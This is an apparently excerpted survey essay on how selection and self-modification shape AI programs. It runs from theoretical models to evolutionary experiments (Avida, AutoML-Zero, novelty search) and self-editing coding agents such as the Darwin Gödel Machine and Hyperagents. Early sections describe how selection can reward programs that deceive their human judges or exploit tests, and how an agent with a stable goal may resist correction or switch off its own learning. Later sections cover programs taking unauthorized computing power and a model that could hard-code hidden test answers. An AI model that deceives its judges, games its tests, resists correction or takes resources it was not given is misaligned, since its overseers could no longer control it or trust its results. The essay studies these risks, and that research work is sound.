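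The outcome depends largely on whether one program can come close to the limits on both usefulness and deception. Suppose that deceiving people takes capacity away from useful work. A program with 4 points from usefulness and 4 from deception would displace one with 6 from usefulness and 1 from deception, because its total is 8 rather than 7. People would then get less useful work and more deception. But if a program with 6 points from useful work and none from deception outscored every available mixture, selection would remove deception.

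Harris suggests basing the score on objective tests, so that programs gain nothing by deceiving a person, but accepts that programs might still exploit the tests. The proof also holds if the second part of the score comes from a flaw in an automatic test. If tests replace the human judge, selection promotes exploiting the tests instead of deceiving a person, which helps only if it is less dangerous.

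The model leaves out programs that communicate, merge their code or adjust their designs in response to what people reward. A program that could work out what its judges liked would presumably reach the high-scoring kinds of deception sooner.

### Would a program keep its own goal?

In Harris's model, a goal inside a program matters only through its effect on *Q*, the successors that the program designs. That effect lasts only as long as the successors inherit the goal.

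In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goal. As Everitt and colleagues summarize his reasoning, a system is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions also work towards it. Changing the goal would therefore usually be a mistake by the standard of the current goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches the same conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases the value it expects.

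Everitt and colleagues showed that the argument depends on how the agent calculates value. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface. At each step it receives a reward between 0 and 1, depending on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won. It then finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

The paper defines three kinds of agent, which are easier to compare with invented numbers. Suppose an agent values each step's reward at 0.9 times the one before, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. Playing properly earns an average of 0.5 per step, for a total of 5. After the edit, the agent would have no reason to play well and would earn only 0.1 per step by the original standard, for a total of 1.

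| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Version it expects to choose future moves | Value of making the edit | Value of not making it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either | 10 | 5 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current self | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its current one | Its edited self | 1 | 5 | Refuses the edit |

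Omohundro's conclusion holds only for the realistic agent. The hedonistic agent wants the edit because it counts the inflated utility as real. The ignorant agent has the right goal but doesn't foresee that the edit will change how it plays, so it might make the edit by accident.

For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues proved that if the first version chooses optimally, every later version acts as well as the first would have, judged by the original utility function. This improves on the 2011 result, which assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. Their agent can break ties in any way and still makes only harmless changes.

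A stable goal is not always desirable. If the designers specified the goal badly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If the agent is supposed to learn its goal over time, it may switch off the learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, because this would change only the utility function's input, not the function itself.

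### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem requires an agent that always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that fall slightly short. Their "*ε*-optimizer" starts with a plan whose expected total value is at most *ε* below the best possible. If it can modify itself, its expected loss from step *t* onward can be as large as

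min(*ε*/*γ*^(*t* − 1), 1/(1 − *γ*)),

where *γ* is the discount factor, 0.9 in the chess example. The second quantity, 1/(1 − *γ*), is the most that any agent can lose.

With *γ* = 0.9 and *ε* = 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 by step 23 and about 1 by step 45. By step 67 it reaches the maximum of 10, so the agent may achieve nothing from then on.

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. Suppose the agent considers a successor that will behave perfectly for 66 steps and uselessly forever after. Discounted to the first step, the loss from that failure is 10 × 0.9^66, or about 0.0096. This is less than 0.01, so the agent may accept the successor and still count as an *ε*-optimizer. An agent that cannot modify itself and stays within *ε* of the best choice in every situation never loses more than *ε*.

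Other kinds of error don't grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues also considered agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, model of the world or discount factor. If the utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 in every situation, the loss is at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however many times the agent rewrites itself. If the agent's predictions are wrong by at most 0.01, the loss is at most about 1.65. Such an agent never makes a change that it judges to be worse, so its original error stays roughly the same size.

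These results are worst cases rather than forecasts, because in the model, the agent can make any modification at any time and nobody can correct it. Outside tests would help only if they lasted long enough. For example, a 50-step trial would miss the failure of the successor that fails at step 67.

### Edits that outgrow the evidence

A program can also keep its goal but lose the ability to learn how to achieve it. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when a program that edits its own learning method can still learn reliably from a limited number of examples.

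They use a standard definition of learning, in which a family of prediction rules is learnable if some method, given enough examples from any source, will very probably pick a rule almost as good as the best in the family. The number of examples needed depends on the family's capacity. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.

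In one example, a program sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. It raises the polynomial's degree whenever this increases its own measure of success. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 different points, even random ones. With 20 examples, a program that reached degree 19 could get a perfect score on them without having learned anything about new cases, even though each increase in degree had looked like an improvement by its own measure.

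Wang and colleagues proved that a self-modifying program keeps its guarantee of learning if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of the whole set of rules it could reach through its own edits. Limiting each version separately is not enough. A version that contains a single rule has a VC dimension (a measure of capacity) of zero, but a program that can move among an unlimited number of such versions may be able to reach every possible rule.

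One proposal is to accept an edit only if it passes two "gates". It must improve the score on separate validation data by a set margin, and it must keep capacity under a cap that depends on the number of examples. The proofs assume that all examples come independently from one unchanging source and that the validation data are independent of the training data. A program breaks the first assumption if it changes the world it learns from, and it weakens the second if it tests thousands of edits on the same validation set. The theorem's guarantees also have to hold for every possible source of data. Large neural networks often predict well with far more capacity than such guarantees allow, so a program that exceeds the cap won't necessarily fail.

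*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to human control. Ratings, written principles and other corrections from people are also limited evidence that a program has to learn from. If its edits expand its capacity without limit, it may satisfy every correction it has received and still behave wrongly in new situations. This is an argument by analogy with the theorem, and no experiment supports it, but it identifies how people could lose influence over a program that never rejected their goal.

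### Selection by the environment

Some writers on AI risk argue that if an AI maintained itself without people, the environment would eventually override any chosen goal. Such an AI must keep making replacements for worn-out hardware, and it keeps learning new code. Some variants of its code and hardware will happen to promote their own maintenance and copying, and these will become more common whether or not they serve the goal. A controller can correct the departures it detects, but it can track only a small part of the effects that so many components have on the world, while selection acts on all of them.

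*Evolving AI* (2026), a blog post about a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people choose which programs reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which variation and selection happen without outside control. The paper predicts that selfish replication in the ecosystem scenario will produce cheating and parasitism.

Harris's convergence theorem describes breeding, because people control *F*. If a program could also obtain computing power that nobody had granted it, its real score would be the sum of what people gave it and what it took. The deception result would then apply with unauthorized copying in place of deception. Even a small advantage would be enough, since a variant that secured 5% more copies per generation than a rival that started with equal numbers would outnumber it by about 130 to 1 after 100 generations.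 Locking copies would keep their goal from drifting but wouldn't stop other programs from outnumbering them.

But the pessimistic argument depends on variants that differ in how fast they spread and that pass this difference on. Computers can copy software exactly and check each copy against a reference. If all copies are identical, the variance in the Price equation is zero and selection has no effect. Pessimists reply that a system has to change to learn, and that comparing newly learned code with a reference copy cannot show whether the new code is harmful.

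Checks don't have to catch every departure from the goal to keep departures rare. Suppose variants that depart from the goal spread 1% faster per generation than variants that keep it, and checks remove a fraction *c* of them each generation. While these variants are rare, their number multiplies by 1.01 × (1 − *c*) per generation, so it shrinks if *c* is more than about 1%. New departures would keep appearing, but they would stay rare if few arose in each generation.

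However, *c* won't be the same for every variant. The variants that spread will be those that the checks miss, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria, a comparison that *Evolving AI* also makes. Whether the goal survives therefore depends on how often undetectable variants with an advantage arise. Harris's theorems don't give this rate, and neither do the pessimists, although some of them expect the process to take a few hundred years at most. Their critics think an AI good at correcting its own errors could keep the drift too small to measure for billions of years.

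## Experiments with random edits and a score

Harris's theorems do not establish how long selection takes to find anything useful. Experimenters have measured this in systems that make random edits, so any direction must come from the score and the retention rule.

### Avida

Avida is a software world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for space. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it to test whether random copying errors could build a complicated function. They started each population with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do nothing else. Each time a program copied an instruction, it had a 0.25% chance of writing a different one, picked at random from the 26 available. Each copy also had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. The new program replaced a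 neighbour or its parent, so programs that copied themselves faster crowded out slower ones.

The researchers steer only by deciding what makes a program run faster. They don't inspect the programs and remove the bad ones. A program gets extra processing time for reading 32-bit strings and outputting the correct result of a logical operation on them. NOT, one of the easiest operations, doubles a program's speed. AND quadruples it, so a program that does both runs eight times as fast. The hardest of the nine rewarded operations is EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. It multiplies the speed by 32. The language has only one logical instruction, and EQU needs at least five uses of it, with other instructions to move data between those uses. The shortest version of EQU the researchers could write by hand took 19 instructions.

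When all nine operations earned a reward, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. None of the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU evolved it, even though they tried more programs, an average of about 21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million.

Without the smaller rewards, a program with half the machinery for EQU copies itself no faster than one with none, so selection doesn't favor it, and later copying errors break what it has. With the smaller rewards, a program that happens to perform NOT may soon have thousands of descendants. Any of them may get the next useful error, and selection removes those that lose the function. Later functions also reuse parts of earlier ones. The researchers took the first program to perform EQU in one population and blanked out its 60 instructions one at a time. EQU needed 35 of them, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler operations. A single copying error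 was able to complete EQU only because the program already had the other parts.

The rewards didn't have to mark out one correct route to EQU. In another 360 populations, the researchers left one or two of the simpler operations unrewarded, covering every such combination. EQU still evolved in 124 of them (34%), compared with 46% when every reward was in place, and chance could explain the difference.

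Some of the routes to EQU also included mutations that lowered the score. In the population that the researchers traced in detail, the mutation just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever carried it. The next mutation produced EQU, and when the researchers reversed the harmful one, EQU disappeared. The same was true of two other populations among the 23. These routes were possible because Avida let a less fit program live long enough to reproduce. A rule that rejected every edit that lowered the score would have blocked them, though EQU might still have evolved by another route.

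Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that builds on simpler rewarded ones. They replied that this is exactly what evolutionary theory requires. That is a good answer about biology, but the complaint also describes how to aim a program at a chosen outcome. People chose EQU by writing a table of rewards, and programs evolved it only when the table also rewarded simpler functions.

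### AutoML-Zero

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used random edits to find programs that learn from data. An outside system made the edits rather than the programs themselves, so the experiment is evidence only about scoring programs and choosing which to keep.

Each candidate program has three lists of instructions, for setting up its memory, making predictions and learning from examples. The instructions are operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a number by a vector. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. Every list starts empty. The system repeatedly picks about ten programs at random from its population, copies the highest-scoring one and usually makes one random edit to the copy. The edit may insert or delete an instruction, change one detail of an instruction, or replace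 a whole list with random instructions. The copy then replaces the oldest program in the population, however good that program is.

To measure what selection contributes, the researchers compared evolution with random search, which writes every program from scratch and keeps the best. They made the problem easier for both methods by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing the length of each list. For data that follow a straight-line formula, about one random program in ten million did better than a standard hand-written learner. Evolution was only five times as efficient, but the gap widened as the tasks got harder. When a small neural network generated the data, random search found nothing, while evolution still succeeded. Real and colleagues attribute the difference to intermediate discoveries, which evolution can build on but random search has to make all at once.

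In the same experiment, the result closely followed the score. When the score came from a single task, evolution found a program with the right formula and the right weights written in as constants, so it could not have learned anything else. When the score came from 100 tasks that each needed different weights, evolution produced code that learns the weights by backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network. In another test, the researchers started from a working network and allowed it only ten passes through 800 examples. All 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks during training, a well-known way to train quickly. With 100 passes, only 3 of 30 runs evolved one.

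In a less restricted search using small photographs, evolution started from empty programs. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved programs beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of image classes the search had not used. The best program reached 84.1% accuracy on the final test, compared with 82.2% for the network.

At the speeds the paper gives, 10,000 processes running for five days would test at least nine trillion programs. Random editing is practical when a test takes less than a millisecond. In the solar-panel experiment each test took an hour, so nine trillion tests would take one machine about a billion years.

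### The success-story algorithm

AutoML-Zero can give every candidate the same test, but a program that rewrites itself while it works has only one history, and each change affects everything that comes later, including later changes. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) proposed a rule for deciding which changes to keep in this situation, in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*.

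The learner draws its actions from a table of probabilities called its policy. Some actions change the policy, so the learner can alter both how it behaves and how it alters itself. Before each change, it saves the old values on a stack. From time to time, it checks whether reward has arrived faster since the most recent surviving change than since the one before. If not, it undoes the most recent change by restoring the old values, then repeats the check on the changes that remain.

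Suppose a learner has collected 100 units of reward by step 1,000, an average of 0.1 per step. It changed itself at step 400, when it had 30 units, and again at step 800, when it had 78. Since the first change it has earned 70 units in 600 steps, or about 0.117 per step. Since the second it has earned 22 in 200 steps, or 0.11. The second change fails the check because 0.11 is less than 0.117, so the learner undoes it, even though 0.11 is better than its lifetime average. It keeps the first change because 0.117 is more than 0.1.

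In general, if *R*(*t*) is the total reward by time *t* and the surviving changes began at times *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₖ, the algorithm enforces

*R*(*t*)/*t* < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₁))/(*t* − *t*₁) < … < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*ₖ))/(*t* − *t*ₖ).

The time that the learner spends changing and testing itself counts against it. An early change also gets credit for reward that arrives much later, so the learner can keep a change whose only merit is that it made later changes better. Any later check can still undo an earlier change.

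In one experiment, the policy set the probability of each of seven simple instructions in each of 50 memory cells. One of the instructions raised a probability in the policy by 15%. All instructions were equally likely at first, so the learner began by changing itself at random, but each surviving change affected which changes it made next. Its task was to calculate *x* + *y*, then *x* + *y* − *z*, then the square, fourth power and eighth power of *x* + *y* − *z*. After about 100 million trials, it calculated the eighth power almost perfectly. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed about 10^17 trials. The learner had made roughly 500,000 changes to itself, and only about 200 were still in force at the end.

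The undo rule was only partly responsible for that speed. The researchers also moved on to a harder function gradually, as the learner improved, which provided intermediate steps much like Avida's smaller rewards. They did not report a run of this task without the rule.

They did compare results with and without the undo rule for a different learner, which looked for goals in a maze. It used a version of Levin's search and made the instructions of each successful program more likely in future, so its changes were directed rather than random. Over a series of increasingly difficult goal sets, it needed 1.82 million steps without the rule and 873,000 with it. At one point it had adapted so closely to the shortest solution for the fifth goal that the sixth became hard to find. After a long stretch without reward, the rule undid some of that adaptation and the search sped up.

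The rule evaluates each change on a single stretch of experience, so a coincidence can look like success. The learner keeps a useless change if the tasks happen to get easier just afterwards, and may undo a useful one if they get harder. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept that the method makes little sense where reward falls whatever the learner does, and they don't guarantee that it finds the best policy.

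### A maze with a misleading score

Rewarding a higher score works only if raising the score leads towards the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They evolved small neural networks to drive a simulated robot through a maze in a fixed time. They changed the networks using a method called NEAT, which randomly alters connection strengths and occasionally adds neurons or connections.

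The obvious score is the robot's straight-line distance from the goal when time runs out, with shorter distances scoring higher. But the maze has dead ends that stop just short of the goal, and the correct route first leads away from it. A robot in a dead end therefore scores higher than one that has started along the correct route.

Lehman and Stanley compared this score with novelty search, which ignores the goal when selecting robots. Novelty search scores each robot by how far its final position is from those of its nearest neighbours, among both the current robots and an archive of earlier ones. Once many robots have ended in a dead end, stopping there earns almost nothing, so a robot has to end somewhere new to score well. Lehman and Stanley also tried giving robots random scores, with everything else unchanged.

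| Basis of the score | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of final position | 40 of 40 runs solved | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, scoring robots by closeness to the goal was no better than scoring them at random. Lehman and Stanley call such a score deceptive because it leads the search the wrong way. The search discards its stepping stones, the versions it has to pass through to reach the goal, because they score poorly. Lehman and Stanley compare a deceptive score to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls and loosens only when the wearer pushes both fingers further in.

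A score based on the remaining distance along the corridors would not have been deceptive. But writing that score requires a map of the route, just as writing a score that counts correct bits requires knowing the answer.

The result also held outside mazes. In a simulation of a two-legged robot, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for search that rewarded distance. Rewarding distance favoured robots that fell as far forwards as possible, and falling is a poor start for learning to walk.

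### The case for abandoning objectives

Kenneth Stanley drew a broader conclusion, which Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* traces to Picbreeder, a website he built with his students. Visitors picked one of 15 computer-generated images, and the site mutated the network behind it to produce 15 more. Stanley once chose an image that resembled an alien's face, and over several generations its eyes moved down and became the wheels of a car. He doubted he would ever have got the car by trying to breed one. When he traced the ancestry of other striking images on the site, nearly all had come from images that looked completely different.

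Researchers who favour this "open-ended" approach think the same holds for most ambitious goals. For example, rewarding whatever looked most like a laptop would not have produced one in the age of vacuum tubes. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its score is as a guide to reaching it. These researchers think it is better to collect many different stepping stones without judging where they lead. Coding agents that keep archives of earlier versions borrow part of this idea.

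A program called Go-Explore gives the position some support. It played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* by storing every new situation it reached, returning to a stored one and trying random actions from there. According to Quanta Magazine, it beat the human world record without any reward for collecting keys or getting nearer to the end. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux and Laflaquière, 2020) adds theoretical support by showing that selecting for novelty also favours programs whose mutated offspring behave in varied ways, even when the range of possible behaviour is limited. The search therefore becomes better at exploring, even though it doesn't select for that ability directly.

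If the open-ended view is right, rewarding a self-rewriting program for apparent progress toward a difficult outcome may make it less likely to reach that outcome. But Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better" than search with an objective, and they expect it to fail in some domains.

### What novelty search leaves to people

One such failure appears in their own paper. When they removed two outer walls from the hard maze, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, and search by closeness in only 2. A robot that leaves the maze can always reach a new place by heading in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about corridors.

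Later work describes the same weakness. *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* (2013) warns that novelty search may spend most of its time on irrelevant behaviour if the space of behaviours is vast or includes features unrelated to the task. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018) also finds that the search can become unfocused in large spaces. *BR-NS* (2021) explains a further problem with measuring novelty by distance. When a description of behaviour has many dimensions, the nearest and furthest neighbours are often almost equally far away, so distance is a poor measure of what is new.

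Novelty search can still work when the space of behaviours is large. Lehman and Stanley also described each robot by its position at 200 moments instead of one, which made 400 numbers, and novelty search solved the enclosed maze about as quickly as before. They think it helped that NEAT starts with small networks, which tend to behave simply, and reaches chaotic behaviour late. The maze's walls presumably helped too, by limiting where the robots could go. Software in general has no such limit, since a program can produce endless different useless outputs.

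People also direct these searches more than the phrase "abandoning objectives" suggests. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues that somebody has to choose how novelty search measures behaviour, so what it explores reflects that person's beliefs. In the maze, the researchers chose to measure each robot's final position, which determines whether it has reached the goal. When they instead measured only each robot's distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. On Picbreeder, visitors decided which images to keep at every step, so their interest served as the score.

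Someone also has to recognise the useful result. In the maze, novelty search tested every robot against the goal so that it could stop when one got there. Without that test, it would have kept producing robots that ended in slightly different places, and its score did not reward improving a solution once it had found one. This matters because, as Quanta Magazine points out, most people have a particular problem they want to solve.

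Researchers have therefore combined novelty with a goal. Some add the two scores, while others search for novelty first and improve the most promising results. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), a person picks promising candidates with help from both kinds of search. Lehman and Stanley report that when another researcher repeated the maze experiment, novelty alone reached the goal fastest, but novelty combined with closeness found more exact solutions.

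## Experiments in which language models edit their own agent code

AutoML-Zero could rely on random edits because each test took less than a millisecond. A coding agent can spend hours on a set of test tasks, so a search may try fewer than a hundred versions of its agent code. Researchers have therefore had language models write the edits, hoping that a model trained on human code will propose changes worth testing.

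*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model agent that edits its own code. Like the Gödel machine, it rewrites itself, but it tests changes on programming tasks instead of proving that they are improvements. Several later designs extend this system.

### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The search begins with one agent, a simple Python program that calls Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The program gives the model one tool for running commands and another that can only display or overwrite whole files. One experiment used tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and another used tasks from Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages. A task counts as solved if the agent's code passes hidden tests.

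Each iteration starts by drawing a parent from the archive. An agent that solved a fraction *α* of its tasks and has *n* working children gets the weight

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

and its chance of becoming the parent is its share of the total weight. Suppose the archive holds three agents. The first solved 50% of its tasks and has four children, the second solved 40% and has one, and the third solved 20% and has none. Their chances are about 35%, 48% and 17%. The second agent is the likeliest choice because it is nearly as good as the first and the search has explored it less.

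A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then proposes a change to the parent. It reads the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, and the hidden tests for that task with their results. The researchers instruct it to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability rather than a fix for that task. It writes the improvement up as a feature request, which the parent carries out on its own code like any other programming job. Zhang and colleagues think the agent could do the diagnosis itself, but they chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models they could use. Because o1 sees the hidden tests, it could suggest hard-coding the answers. The researchers checked the logs and edits for this and found no sign of it.

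The child then attempts 10 tasks to test whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more, and on SWE-bench the strongest agents attempt another 140. A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores worse than its parent. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, so about half of the edits broke the agent even though a capable model made each one for a stated reason.

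The retention rule barely selects for high scores. Scores matter mainly in the draw for parents, where better agents get more chances to produce children. The failure log also directs the process by shaping each edit before it is scored.

An agent could rewrite its own tools, prompts and workflow, but not the language model's weights, the diagnosing model and its instructions, the rules for the archive, or the benchmark. People therefore always chose the outcome from outside the program, by picking the tests.

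### What 80 iterations achieved

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the score rose 24 points (from 14.0% to 38.0%) on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only 16.5 points (from 14.2% to 30.7%) on the full benchmark. Some of the larger gain was probably specific to those 50 tasks, and some was probably luck, since the best of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

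These figures are still useful for comparing versions of the method, but they no longer indicate what coding agents can do. In the experiments in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, a small open model scored 68.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks before the agent had edited anything.

The path to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. The search continued from both and eventually produced an agent better than all its ancestors. A rule that rejected every lower-scoring child would have ruled out this path, as it would have ruled out some of the routes to EQU in Avida.

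It is less clear how much of the gain came from better methods rather than more effort per task. Some of the edits made the agent attempt a task several times and had another model choose the best attempt. The better agents cost more to run, although some expensive ones did worse than cheaper ones. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, recommends comparing the updated agent with a frozen one under matched conditions on held-out tasks, because extra attempts, extra computation or familiarity with the test can otherwise look like improvement. Matching conditions here would mean giving the starting agent the same budget per task as the final one.

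### Removing one part at a time

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system. In the first, the original agent made every edit, so later agents could improve at the tasks but had no influence on how they were edited. The second had no archive and always edited the latest working version. The third kept the archive but always edited the best agent in it. This copies the approach of the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which Maxime Robeyns and colleagues developed at about the same time.

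| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the original agent, left unchanged, made all the edits, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the program getting better at rewriting itself. The rest may have, and there is some independent evidence for this. Only 32.5% of the agents produced by the unchanged editor could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system.

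The version without an archive made almost no progress. This is not clear evidence for exploring many paths, because removing the archive also removed the score's more basic role in deciding which version the system edited next. A working child always replaced its parent, however badly it scored. The edits were still directed, since o1 read the failure logs and recommended improvements. These results suggest that plausible edits from a language model produce almost no improvement if nothing favours the ones that turn out well.

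Always editing the best agent restores that influence and accounts for more than half of the full system's gain on both benchmarks. Drawing from the whole archive adds another 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, though 8 points on Polyglot is only four of 50 tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the table gives a single figure for each reduced version. The full system, the version with a fixed editor and the version without an archive all ran for the same number of iterations, but a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run of either reduced version cost about $10,000.

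None of these versions replaces the model's edits with random ones, so the experiment cannot show how much the diagnosis contributed. Random changes to characters would be too weak a control, since nearly all of them would break the program. A more useful control would have the same model propose improvements without seeing any failure logs. If the search did equally well, the logs would be adding nothing, and the direction of the search would come from the score and the model's general knowledge of good coding agents.

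### Whether the gains carried over

Testing the best agent from each run on the other benchmark also shows whether its improvements transfer. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in that run, almost as good as the 30.7% scored by the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent's gain on SWE-bench was much smaller, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

The edits also helped language models other than the one that wrote them. The researchers replaced the model inside the finished agents. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the starting agent code scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved code scored 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%.

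The Polyglot results are weaker. The agent ran on o3-mini during the search. When the researchers replaced it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved code scored 33.3% and the starting code 32.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 36.8% and 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalize, but a difference of about 1.3 points on this benchmark is only three tasks. Because the score measures the whole agent, including the model, the search on Polyglot may largely have corrected weaknesses of o3-mini that the other two models didn't have.

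### Judging a parent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent both favour agents that score well when choosing which to modify next. In Harris's model of programs that design their successors, a program's own score poorly predicted how its line of descendants would grow. The Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses this by rating each agent on the results of its whole line.

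According to *Mendel Gödel Machine*, the system chooses which agent to edit by adding up the successes and failures of each agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks and its two children solved 2 of 10 each, while agent B solved 5 of 10 and its two children solved 7 and 8. A scored higher than B, but A and its children solved 10 of 30 tasks in total, and B and its children solved 20 of 30, so the system will usually edit B.

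To choose which agent to edit, the system draws a random success rate for each one from a distribution based on its line's test record, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when the line has few results and narrows as they accumulate. This technique, called Thompson sampling, sometimes picks agents from lines with few tests and poor records, since those results may have been due to chance, but rarely picks agents from lines that have failed repeatedly.

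A line's average can still mislead. If an agent has one excellent child and three poor ones, the agent will look like a bad parent, even though the search was meant to find agents like the excellent child. The system can still find that child because it also keeps a record for the child's own line.

### Letting the program edit its editing procedure

Another limitation is that the Darwin Gödel Machine rewards agents for solving programming tasks, which measures their skill at self-editing only indirectly. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at these tasks will also be better at editing itself. They contrast this approach with the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), an earlier system by Eric Zelikman and colleagues in which one program generates others and is updated according to how well they score. They object that a good score on the final task does not always reflect the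 skills that self-improvement requires.

It is reasonable to assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at rewriting its own program, but improvement at most other tasks, such as writing poetry, would not necessarily help. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore put two parts into one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent reads earlier versions and their results and changes the code, including its own. The system does not use o1 with fixed instructions to choose the next improvement.

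The idea of a program changing the part of itself that makes changes is much older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could rewrite its own rules of thumb for solving problems. Its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted its output and removed unproductive rules. In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, the system did this sorting automatically, but the rules for choosing parents and testing agents were again fixed, and the program could not change them.

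Making the editor editable brought no clear advantage in coding. Across five runs, the modified system's median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, similar to the original system's rise to 30.7%. The editable editor did make a difference in predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted or rejected a paper, and in writing reward functions, the formulas that score how well a simulated four-legged robot is doing as it learns to move.

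| Version | Paper decisions, test score | Robot rewards, test score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions rewritten by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The original system failed on the new tasks because its fixed instructions were about improving coding agents. After the researchers rewrote those instructions for the new tasks, it did nearly as well as the hyperagents, and the difference was not statistically significant. The editable procedure therefore worked about as well as having a person rewrite the instructions.

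The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 also overstates what the agents learned about papers. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so the first useful edit only had to fix the format. Figures in one of the system's saved notes imply that half the papers were accepted and half rejected, so guessing in the correct format would score about 0.5. An existing hand-built reviewer scored 0.630.

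The same notes show how the meta agent aimed its edits. One version had judged 63% of the papers correctly but rejected too many good ones. Another was more balanced and judged 61% correctly. An attempt to improve on both accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The meta agent recorded this as an overcorrection, wrote stricter grounds for rejection and set the next version a target of 62 to 64% accuracy, with 55 to 65% of papers rejected. The researchers had provided neither the notes nor the targets. The program had added a memory to itself and was using it to set intermediate goals, although the final goal was still the score that people had chosen.

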